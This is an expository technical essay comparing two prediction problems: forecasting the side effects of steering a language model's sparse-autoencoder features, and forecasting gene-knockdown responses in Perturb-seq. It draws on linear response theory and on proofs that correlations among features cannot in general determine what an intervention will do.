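# Predicting the effects of steering a language model from correlations among its internal features

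## The prediction problem and the systems it concerns

Steering a language model means changing some of the numbers inside it while it runs, to alter what it writes. Developers use steering to make a model more cautious or more concise, or to suppress a fault, without retraining it. The change usually also shifts other internal quantities, and with them behaviours that nobody meant to alter. The prediction problem is to work out these effects before making the change, if possible from patterns in the unedited model, such as which parts of it tend to be active together.

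Cell biologists have a similar problem. They can turn down one gene and measure how thousands of others respond, but they cannot do this for every gene and every combination, so they try to predict the results of experiments they have not run. They have large shared datasets to practise on, and they have already found that some elaborate predictors did no better than an average.

### Inside a language model

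A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Within each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms it at each position. The model uses the final total to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since every layer works on the running total, an edit at layer 12 can affect every layer after it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

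Directions in the stream often track something a person would recognise, while single entries rarely do. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or mentions of a particular city. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who publish on the Transformer Circuits Thread, usually describe an activation as the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active.

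A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such a sum from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into feature values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $d_f$ is the decoder direction of feature $f$, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that dictionaries usually have 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. Nobody specifies the features' meanings in advance, so people or other language models label them afterwards from the texts on which they are active.

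Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations $h$. This vector is often a feature's decoder direction $d_f$ times a strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_f$. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation $z_f$ to zero or to an average value. Setting it to zero turns $h$ into $h - z_f d_f$. The difference matters for prediction because this kind of steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while the edit from zero-ablation is proportional to the feature's activation.

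In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model's replies focus on the bridge. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 features related to social bias and found less clear-cut effects. Raising the steering factor from −5 to 5 on a feature active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score on a standard test by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active in texts about age bias. Steering factors in this range left the model's general ability largely intact, but steering can also reduce it. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) applied an automatic feature-steering tool to Llama-8B with 14 different steering requests in *Mind the Performance Gap*, and average accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from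 64% to 46%. The changes that steering causes in later features, output probabilities or generated text are its downstream effects.

### Inside a cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, and for protein-coding genes the RNA is the template for a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of its RNA in the cell. Two variants of the gene-editing tool CRISPR change expression without cutting the DNA. CRISPR interference uses a disabled Cas9 protein with a repressor attached to lower a gene's expression (a knockdown). CRISPR activation uses an activator instead of a repressor to raise it. In both cases, a short guide RNA directs the protein to the gene.

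Perturb-seq combines these tools with single-cell sequencing. Researchers deliver many different guides to a large pool of cells, then measure which guide each cell contains and how strongly the cell expresses each gene. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, targeted 9,866 genes in a human leukaemia cell line. Their screens together covered more than 2.5 million cells, with a median of over 100 cells per perturbation. In the leukaemia cells, the median knockdown reduced the target's expression by 85.5%, but only about 31% of perturbations detectably shifted the overall expression pattern, so a forecast of no detectable shift would be right for most of them.

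The screens have grown since. Zhang Mengran (2026), in *最庞大人体免疫细胞功能图谱绘成*, reports one that switched off about 12,800 genes, one at a time, across 22 million human T cells. Testing single genes is thus feasible, at least in a few cell types, but testing all their combinations is not. The MANE reference list of human protein-coding genes has 19,338 records in version 1.4, according to *A visualization tool for individual gene expression profiles among males and females*. That many genes form about 187 million pairs. At 100 cells per pair, testing them all would take nearly 19 billion cells, about 850 times as many as the T cell screen used, and would cover only one cell type under one condition. Even a small set of genes can have too many pairs to test in the laboratory. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*,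 took 102 genes, which form 5,151 pairs, and had measurements of 128 pairs to train on.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs, and each pair can be tested at different strengths, at different layers and with different prompts. Each trial is far cheaper than a cell experiment, but thorough measurement still takes many trials. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, generated about 128,000 texts per model to measure how about 50 steering directions, used one at a time, affect 67 behaviours.

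### The task

Let $y$ stand for the full list of downstream measurements. In a cell these are the expression levels of thousands of genes. In a language model they may be the values of later features, the logits, or scores that a judge gives the generated text. The effect of an intervention $a$ is the vector

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid a\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \text{no intervention}\,]$$

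where the averages run over cells or over prompts. The task is to produce an estimate $\hat\Delta(a)$ from whatever information is available before anyone carries out $a$. A fair test uses held-out interventions, meaning ones whose results played no part in building the predictor.

Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without a knockdown. Replogle and colleagues instead compare perturbed cells with control cells whose guides target nothing. A language model can process the same prompt with and without an edit, which gives the exact difference for that prompt. Steering researchers can therefore see how an effect varies across contexts, which biologists must infer from two populations of cells.

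Many forecasts cover less than the whole vector. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, predicts two summaries of the changes that steering causes over a set of contexts. Stability is how consistently steering a feature pushes the output in the same direction across contexts. Duan measures it by computing the cosine between the logit change in each context and the average change. Collateral spread concerns how many other features move and how far. Duan counts, in each context, the features in a fixed downstream panel that shift by more than 0.05, and divides the average count by the average size of the logit change.

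These summaries are useful for choosing among features, but they don't show which behaviours change. Two features could have the same stability and spread while one disturbs refusals and the other disturbs punctuation. Ong and colleagues ask for a ranking of behaviours by how strongly each will change, and a separate prediction of whether each will rise or fall. An accurate $\hat\Delta(a)$ would give both. It would not give Duan's two summaries, which depend on the change in each context, because averaging over prompts hides how the contexts differ. But nobody can recover the vector from any of these quantities, so success in predicting them is weaker evidence that the effects as a whole are predictable.

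Even when a method predicts the whole vector, evaluators must decide which errors to count. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) mainly uses the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 different measures, because a prediction can match expression levels well but match the changes caused by the perturbation poorly.

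### What a predictor has to work with

The easiest information to obtain comes from observing a system without intervening on it. From a model's recorded activations, or from gene expression in unperturbed cells, one can compute how often each feature or gene is active and how its activity varies with that of the others. This pattern of association is the dependence structure. It can be a covariance matrix, a table of correlations, or a record of co-activation, the tendency of two features to be active on the same inputs. A probe coefficient, the slope from regressing an output on a feature's activation across natural prompts, also comes from observation alone.

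A language model also provides information that a cell does not, because its weights are open to inspection and its computation can be differentiated. For a given prompt, one backward pass (also used in training) yields the gradient, the rate at which an output would change if the activations moved slightly in any direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use the term "intervention attribution" for the product of the gradient and a planned edit, averaged over prompts. It is a first-order estimate of the edit's effect, so it should be most accurate for small edits. Biologists can differentiate a neural network that imitates a cell, but the resulting gradient describes the network rather than the cell itself.

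Finally, there are the measured results of other interventions, such as Perturb-seq data for other genes or a log of earlier steering runs. These take the most resources to collect and are the most similar to the effects we want to predict.

Real methods mix these sources, and their labels can mislead. Duan's predictors are all computed before the intervention. Some are activation statistics, some describe the geometry of the SAE's decoder directions (which training derived from recorded activations), and some use the model's output weights. But Duan fits the regression that combines them to the measured results of steering other features, so the forecast also depends on earlier interventions. GEARS combines Perturb-seq results with a graph of which genes vary together and a curated database of gene functions, which summarizes earlier biological research. Comparing a forecast made from correlations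 alone with one trained on hundreds of interventions is therefore not a fair test. It is more useful to compare forecasts by source, separating what observation can predict from what gradients add and what only past interventions supply.

### Baselines

Testing a predictor also requires simple baselines. A handful are standard in the gene literature, and most of them carry over directly to steering. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues define all the baselines below except the matching mean, which comes from Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*.

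| Baseline | Predicted change | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Zero everywhere | The undisturbed system |
| Mean | The average change over the training interventions | Earlier interventions of any kind |
| Additive, for a pair A and B | $\Delta(A) + \Delta(B)$ | Measured results for A and B singly |
| Matching mean, for a pair A and B | Half of that sum; the overall mean stands in for a gene with no data | Measured results for A, B or other genes |
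| Linear model | The mean plus a fitted correction, $G W p_a$ | Earlier interventions and a short numerical description of each gene |

In the linear model, each row of the matrix $G$ describes one gene whose response the model predicts, and the vector $p_a$ describes the perturbation. Least squares fits the matrix $W$ that links them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues use ten numbers to describe each gene and ten to describe each perturbation. In the basic version, both sets of numbers come from the training experiments.

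Of these, only the no-change baseline needs no intervention data. The mean baseline is crude because it makes the same forecast for every new target, but it captures systematic variation, the part of the response that most perturbations share regardless of target. For example, if many different knockdowns slow cell growth in the same way, the mean will include that effect. The mean baseline has been hard to beat. As late as December 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) presented beating it as something that set their model apart, in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*.

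### Features that predict and features that control

The prediction problem matters in practice because people usually choose features by observing a model and then use them to intervene on it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives a typical example. A model prompted in English had mixed Chinese into its answer, so the researchers ranked SAE features by how strongly each was active on the faulty response and found one for Chinese. When they suppressed it, the Chinese text disappeared.

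Statistical importance does not always predict the effect of ablating a feature. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by a statistical measure of their importance to the answer across natural prompts. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter of the size. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

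Galeone and colleagues found a starker case in how Gemma 2-2B handles questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier on the activations perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. Yet adding the direction that distinguishes them made the model refuse less and fabricate more. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not change refusals. A direction that detects a behaviour can sometimes also control it. When they studied whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single direction both identified the behaviour and, when added, reversed it on every query.

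Bhalla and colleagues call this the "predict/control discrepancy", a term they credit to Wattenberg and Viégas. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reflect it in *AXBENCH* by scoring concept detection and steering as separate tasks. For an SAE, they use the encoder's vectors to detect and the decoder's to steer, which suggests why the discrepancy exists. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the effect of adding its decoder direction depends on what the later layers do with it. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations provides no information about that effect. Guo and colleagues prove that the dependence structure cannot, in general, supply the missing information.

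## When correlations determine an effect and when they do not

In some physical systems, the dependence structure supplies the missing information. For example, a cell may make a single gene's RNA at a constant rate and break it down in proportion to the amount present. Noise moves the amount away from its usual level, and breakdown pulls it back. If someone raises the production rate slightly, breakdown also limits how far the level rises. When breakdown is slow, the amount therefore varies a lot on its own and rises a lot when production increases, so its natural variation shows how far a change in production would move it.

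Physicists have relied on this connection since Einstein's work on Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a liquid. Einstein linked how fast the particles spread out on their own to how fast they drift under a weak force. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues, 2008) reviews the theory that followed and its uses. For example, researchers can simulate an unstirred liquid and calculate its viscosity from the fluctuations alone.

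### Linear response theory

The general result covers many variables at once. Let the vector $x$ hold each variable's deviation from its usual level. A simple model of how it changes is

$$dx = (Ax + u)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ gives the influence of variable $j$ on the rate of change of variable $i$. The vector $u$ is a constant push, which is zero in the undisturbed system. The term $dW$ is random noise, independent for each variable, and $D$ sets its strength. We assume that disturbances die away over time.

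Once the pushed system has settled, its average rate of change is zero. So $A\langle x\rangle + u = 0$, and the average shift is

$$\Delta X = -A^{-1}u$$

An observer who doesn't know $A$ cannot use this formula directly. But the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the undisturbed system also depends on $A$. In a steady state, noise adds variation exactly as fast as $A$ removes it, which gives

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A^\top = -2D\,I$$

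where $I$ is the identity matrix. Now suppose that $A$ is symmetric, so that any two variables influence each other equally. Then $\Sigma = -D A^{-1}$ solves the equation, because each term on the left becomes $-D\,I$. Substituting this into the formula for the shift gives

$$\Delta X = \tfrac{1}{D}\,\Sigma u$$

The response is proportional to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ times the push, so the predicted effect of pushing variable $j$ is proportional to column $j$ of $\Sigma$.

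The derivation depends on several conditions. Real systems are rarely exactly linear, so the push must be small enough to leave $A$ roughly unchanged. The system must be stationary, meaning that it has settled before the push and again before anyone measures the result. Influence must be reciprocal, which makes $A$ symmetric, and the noise must be equally strong in every variable. For physical systems at equilibrium, Lars Onsager derived reciprocity in 1931 from the fact that the microscopic equations of motion work equally well backwards in time.

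Physicists have disagreed about how small the push must be. In 1971 van Kampen pointed out that nearby trajectories in a chaotic system separate exponentially, so a linear approximation to any one of them soon fails. By his argument, the theory would describe electrons in a conductor for a full second only if the electric field were below $10^{-20}$ volts per metre, but in practice it works for far stronger fields. Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues reply that the theory concerns averages over many trajectories, which change much more smoothly than any single one. Similarly, the average effect over many cells or prompts may be roughly proportional to the push even when individual cases respond erratically.

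Kuznets-Speck, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes*, apply the formula to gene expression in a method they call CIPHER. They also derive it without assuming linear dynamics. Instead, they assume that a push $u$ changes the probability of each state $x$ from $p_0(x)$ to

$$p_u(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{u^\top x}}{Z(u)}$$

where $Z(u)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of $\log Z(u)$ is the average of $x$ under the push, and its second derivative at $u = 0$ is the covariance matrix. So $\Delta X = \Sigma u$, plus an error of order $u^2$.

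This is a strong assumption, because it means that a push changes how often the undisturbed system's states occur but never produces new ones. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues defend it by arguing that a robust system should change as little as possible. Of all the distributions with the new average, the one closest to the original (in KL divergence) has this exponential form. But their argument allows $u$ to have a nonzero entry for every gene. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then $u = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta X$ reproduces any shift, even one unrelated to natural variation. The formula therefore makes a testable prediction only if $u$ is zero for every gene except the targeted one.

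Which covariance predicts a response also depends on what is perturbed. *Kinetic modelling of competition and depletion of shared miRNAs* (2018) models messenger RNAs that compete for the same microRNAs, short RNA molecules that bind to them. In this model, the ordinary covariance of two messenger RNAs describes how the first responds to a slight change in the second's degradation rate. If the second's transcription rate changes instead, the response follows the covariance of the first RNA's level with the logarithm of the second's, and swapping the two RNAs changes this value. CRISPR interference acts on transcription, so in this model the ordinary covariance matrix would be the wrong one for predicting the effect of a knockdown.

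### One-way influence

Two variables are enough to show what happens without reciprocity. Let $x_1$ drive $x_2$ but not the reverse, with $D = 1$ and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Solving the covariance equation and inverting $A$ gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $\Sigma$ are the predicted responses, and the columns of $-A^{-1}$ are the true ones.

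| Push | Predicted shift in $x_1$ | True shift in $x_1$ | Predicted shift in $x_2$ | True shift in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ up by 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The covariance matrix predicts that pushing $x_2$ will move $x_1$ by 0.5, but $x_1$ doesn't move. It also predicts only half the true effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$. More data would not help, since these covariances are exact. Covariance is symmetric by definition, but the effects of two features on each other need not be.

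A different system can have the same covariances. If

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} -1.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $\Sigma$ is exactly as before, but the two variables now influence each other equally, and pushing $x_2$ really does move $x_1$ by 0.5. Nobody could tell the two systems apart from snapshots. There is in fact a continuous family of linear systems with this noise and this $\Sigma$. Across the family, the effect on $x_1$ of a unit push to $x_2$ ranges from about −0.31 to 0.81, so the covariances don't even determine its sign.

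If we also know that $x_2$ has no influence on $x_1$, only one member of the family remains, and it predicts the effects correctly. The same holds for a linear model of this kind with any number of variables, as long as we have measured all of them, know the order in which they influence one another, and know the noise.

Recordings over time also help. Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues derive a generalised relation that holds whether or not the system is at equilibrium. For variables with a Gaussian distribution, let $C(t)$ be the matrix of covariances between each variable now and each variable a time $t$ earlier. The average response at time $t$ to a brief kick is then $C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}$. In the two-variable example this equals

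$$e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ t & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A constant push is equivalent to a long series of kicks. Adding up their effects over all times gives the true response, $-A^{-1}$. Its top-right entry is zero, as it should be, because $x_2$ never affects $x_1$. But Perturb-seq cannot provide $C(t)$, because sequencing destroys the cell.

One-way influence sometimes does little damage. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues show that the covariance matrix still gives the direction of the response if one pattern of change, which they call a soft mode, dies away much more slowly than all the others. Both noise and pushes then show up mostly as movement along that pattern. For example, let

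$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.45 \\ 1.8 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $x_1$ influences $x_2$ four times as strongly as $x_2$ influences $x_1$, and one pattern decays 19 times more slowly than the other. The predicted direction of the response is within 3 degrees of the true direction for either push, compared with 18 degrees in the earlier example. The predicted size is still wrong. Pushing $x_2$ by one unit shifts the two variables by 2.4 and 5.3, but the covariance matrix gives 5.9 and 11.7.

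In this system, though, the responses to the two pushes are only about 5 degrees apart. When a soft mode dominates, covariance predicts the direction of an effect well because different interventions have similar effects. The mean baseline would also do well in such a system.

Correlations can also arise between variables that don't influence each other directly. In *An Exact Model of Fluctuations in Gene Expression*, the covariance of two genes sums over all the ways in which they are "indirectly coupled to each other across the network". If a common regulator raises the expression of two genes, they will be correlated even if changing either one has no effect on the other.

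### Correlation and influence in a transformer

Linear response theory describes a system that noise keeps disturbing and that keeps returning to its usual state. A transformer processing a prompt instead computes each layer once, and the same prompt always gives the same activations, so the variation in its activations comes from differences between prompts. A covariance matrix of features therefore depends on the chosen texts as well as on the model. For example, features for French and for cooking will correlate strongly across a collection of French recipes but not across a collection of French court rulings, although the choice of collection doesn't change the effect of steering either feature on a given prompt.

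Within a single pass through a transformer, a feature can influence only later layers, at the same token and at later tokens. Two features at the same layer and token therefore cannot influence each other, and any correlation between them must come from a shared upstream cause, such as a word in the prompt or the output of an earlier layer. Suppose an upstream signal with variance 1 feeds both features, and each also has independent variation with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5, and regressing one on the other gives a slope of 0.5, but the effect of one on the other is zero. During text generation, steering can also change the next token, which then affects every layer at later positions.

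Steering a feature can still change its neighbours' measured values at the same layer, but for a geometric reason. Adding $\alpha d_f$ to the activation changes the input to another feature's encoder by $\alpha\, e_g \cdot d_f$, where $e_g$ is that feature's encoder vector. The change is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. The directions in a dictionary of 16,000 or more features cannot all be perpendicular in a stream of 2,304 numbers, so some overlap is unavoidable. The overlap depends on the vectors themselves, so two features can overlap even if they are rarely active together.

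To find the effect on a later feature $j$, write its value as a function $\phi_j(h)$ of the activation $h$ at the layer where the steering takes place. For a small push,

$$\phi_j(h + \alpha d_f) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f$$

The dot product with the gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ measures the part of the push that feature $j$ is sensitive to. Some of this sensitivity is direct, because the residual stream carries $d_f$ to later layers. The rest comes from how the attention blocks and feed-forward networks in between respond to the push, which can differ between prompts.

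The formula contains no correlations. Duan uses it to motivate predictors based on decoder geometry and co-activation, reasoning that a direction with many close neighbours, or a feature that is active alongside many others, is more likely to overlap with directions that matter to later features. Co-activation is therefore a proxy for an overlap that one could compute directly. Duan also calls the approximation "motivational only". It misses any feature that the push switches on, because an inactive feature has a gradient of zero in an SAE that sets negative values to zero.

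Researchers can observe a transformer more completely than a cell. Perturb-seq measures RNA but not proteins, so an unmeasured protein can be the common cause of two genes' activity. In a language model, researchers can record every activation at a given layer, at every token position. The later layers compute a fixed function of those activations, so no hidden cause remains. But Guo and colleagues prove that even such a complete record usually doesn't determine the effect of an intervention.

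### Edits outside the observed span

Let $H$ be the activations at all token positions after the first, and let $F(H)$ be an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$, whose average over prompts is $\bar u$. Its intervention attribution is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is an effect, not a steering strength. Let $V$ be the span of the differences between all pairs of observed activations. It contains every direction in which the activations have varied, and all linear combinations of those directions.

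Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues concerns edits whose average $\bar u$ is not entirely inside $V$. For such an edit, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with every possible value of the attribution, positive or negative. The proof constructs alternative functions that fit the data equally well. Pick any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $x_1$, and define

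$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

For every observed activation $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. Hence $F_\zeta$ and $F$ give the same output on every observed prompt, and every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is the same for both. But their gradients differ by $\zeta$ everywhere, so their attributions differ by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$. This difference can take any real value if we choose $\zeta$ to be a suitable multiple of the component of $\bar u$ orthogonal to $V$.

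For example, suppose two prompts have activations $(a,b) = (0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with outputs 0 and 1. The functions $a$, $a + 5b$ and $a - 5b$ all fit these data perfectly, but they predict that increasing $b$ by 1 will change the output by 0, 5 and −5, respectively.

The problem remains even if the output is required to vary smoothly, because the added term is linear and so adds no curvature. It also remains if we measure the full effect of the edit instead of its first-order part, because the full effect also shifts by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$.

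How much this matters in practice depends partly on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues group their prompts by task, answer and length, and each group used for testing has at most eleven prompts. Its activations therefore vary in at most ten directions, out of thousands or more. In the median case, nearly all of the average steering edit lies outside the span. They point out that a small span in the sample doesn't imply a small span in the population. With enough variation, 2,305 prompts could span all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B's stream at one token. Since $H$ covers every position, an edit to a single token would need more prompts, about 23,000 if each has ten positions. A model can process that many prompts quickly, but template tokens that are the same in every prompt may still contribute no variation. Geneticists face a similar limit. *An Exact Model of Fluctuations in Gene Expression*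 notes that a sample covariance matrix cannot be inverted unless the number of samples exceeds the number of variables.

More data would not remove the uncertainty completely. Suppose the observed activations all lie on a short arc of the unit circle. Their differences span the whole plane, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. But we can still add $t(\|x\|^2 - 1)$ to $F$, which is zero on the arc but changes the slope in the outward direction by $2t$. If we allow such functions, pushing activations outward could again have any effect. Also, prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the activations form a set of separate points, and we always need some assumption about how the output behaves between and beyond them.

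The generalised relation from physics fails here for the same reason. It compares the distribution of states before and after a perturbation, so it requires the probability density to be smooth and nowhere zero. But steering can move an activation to a point where the original density is zero.

### How a regression slope differs from the effect

Proposition 1 applies to every observational quantity. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues shows why one common choice, the probe coefficient, can differ from the attribution.

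Let $S$ be a feature's score, the dot product of its unit-length decoder direction with the activation at the final token. Let $\beta$ be the output's probe coefficient on $S$. For a steering edit $u$ that adds one unit of the decoder direction at the final token, the probe implies a change of $\beta$. The attribution is $u\cdot\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the average gradient. Now define

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(H, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

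This vector shows how the whole activation typically changes across prompts when $S$ rises by one unit. Adding and subtracting $v\cdot\gamma$ splits the gap in two:

$$\beta - u\cdot\gamma = (\beta - v\cdot\gamma) + (v - u)\cdot\gamma$$

The Stein residual, $\beta - v\cdot\gamma$, compares a slope fitted across prompts with the model's average local sensitivity. The omitted-variable term, $(v-u)\cdot\gamma$, arises because a natural rise in the score comes with other changes in the activation, while steering changes the activation only along the chosen direction.

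Ablations need one more term, because the size of the edit depends on the prompt. If the model is most sensitive on the prompts where the edit is largest, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong answer. The correction is the edit-gradient covariance. Writing $\rho$ for the change that the probe implies, the full identity is

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

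Guo and colleagues give an example of each term on its own. The last column below shows the actual average change from the whole edit, which follows by direct calculation.

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe implies | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally likely | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
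| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally likely | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The $(X, X)$ example is the simplest case of confounding. The two coordinates are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on $x_2$, so the slope of the output on $x_1$ is 1. Steering raises $x_1$ alone, which doesn't change the output. In the notation above, $v = (1,1)$, $u = (1,0)$ and $\gamma = (0,1)$, so the omitted-variable term is 1, which is the entire difference between the slope and the steering effect. Proposition 1 also applies, because the observed activations vary only along the diagonal and steering moves them off it. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average all fit the data, but they predict effects of 1, 0 and 0.5. Something similar can happen in an SAE when training spreads one concept over several features that tend to be active together.

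In the $x^3$ example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at those points is 3. The attribution is also inexact. A full unit push raises the output by 4 on average, because the curve gets steeper above 1.

In the ablation example, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts, while the attribution is twice as large. The probe is right because the edit moves the activation from 2 to 0, a value that had already occurred, so no extrapolation was necessary. In a real model, ablating one feature while leaving the others alone usually creates a combination that no prompt has produced. Still, the example shows that Theorem 1 measures the distance between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect. For a large edit, that distance doesn't determine whether the prediction is accurate.

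Two properties of SAEs make these gaps likely. First, most SAE features are rarely active, so the size of an ablation varies greatly between prompts. A feature that is active on 1% of prompts, always at the same value, has a standard deviation about ten times its mean. Suppose the model's sensitivity has a standard deviation equal to its mean and a correlation of 0.2 with the feature's activation. The edit-gradient covariance is then about twice as large as the product of the averages. Second, a feature can be active only at earlier tokens. A probe fitted to the final token predicts no change from ablating such a feature, whatever the true effect. Steering uses a fixed edit, so it avoids the edit-gradient covariance, but the other two terms remain. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each of those terms was comparable in size to the probe coefficient.

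### Assumptions that restore prediction

The proof of Proposition 1 requires that if $F$ is a possible response function, then $F$ plus any linear function is possible too. Someone who can rule out some of those alternatives may be able to predict the effect. In the two-variable system, for example, assuming linear dynamics and known noise narrowed the possible effects from any number to a range between −0.31 and 0.81. Assuming reciprocal influence gave a single value of 0.5, which was wrong, while assuming a known direction gave the correct value, 0.

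Reciprocity is hard to defend for cells. Many genes code for proteins that switch other genes on or off, often with no equal influence in return, and a living cell constantly consumes energy and is far from thermal equilibrium. The assumption of a small push is also doubtful, since a typical knockdown removes most of the target's expression. A known order of influence is also hard to justify, because gene networks contain feedback loops and Perturb-seq does not measure proteins.

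A few dominant soft modes are more plausible. Cells coordinate growth and protein production across thousands of genes, and Kuznets-Speck and colleagues found that a typical response involved about three independent patterns. Covariance could then predict the broad direction of a response even though the physical argument for the formula fails. Covariance would be less useful for distinguishing the effects of different genes.

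A transformer fails different conditions. Influence is never reciprocal within a forward pass, and the model has no settling process that could produce a soft mode. But researchers know the order of influence exactly and can record every relevant variable without noise. They don't know how the output responds to activations unlike those they have observed.

One way to fill this gap is to assume that the activations have a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction. Then a classical result, Stein's lemma, gives the average gradient from observation alone, even for a nonlinear output:

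$$\gamma = \Sigma_H^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(H, F(H))$$

where $\Sigma_H$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The first-order effect of any steering edit would follow immediately. This requires regressing the output on the entire activation, since a probe on a single feature would still suffer from omitted variables. But SAE features are zero on most inputs and occasionally large, which is about as far from Gaussian as a distribution can be. If the model's activations really are sums of a few active features, they won't be exactly Gaussian either.

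Another option is to assume the output is linear in the activations. The Stein residual then disappears, and observation determines the effect of any edit inside $V$. Some steering vectors lie in $V$ by design. One common method takes the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that do not. If this difference is computed separately for each token position and added at every position, the edit lies in $V$. A linear output would then change by exactly the observed gap in average output between the two sets of prompts. Linearity is a reasonable assumption over small distances, because any smooth function is approximately linear there. But regressions use prompts whose activations may be far apart, where the assumption can fail, as in the $x^3$ example.

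A weaker assumption is that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two observed activations a distance $r$ apart then determine the slope along the line between them to within $Lr/2$. Closely spaced prompts would therefore give useful bounds, but only in directions where natural activations differ. A single added decoder direction may not be one of them.

The strongest assumption we can make about a language model is that we know its weights, which determine its response function completely. But a forecast that uses the gradient of that function no longer relies on observation alone. Knowing only the architecture rules out fewer response functions. It does exclude some of the alternatives in the proof, in which the output keeps growing in proportion to the size of the push. This cannot happen in most transformers because they rescale activations before each block and before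 the output.

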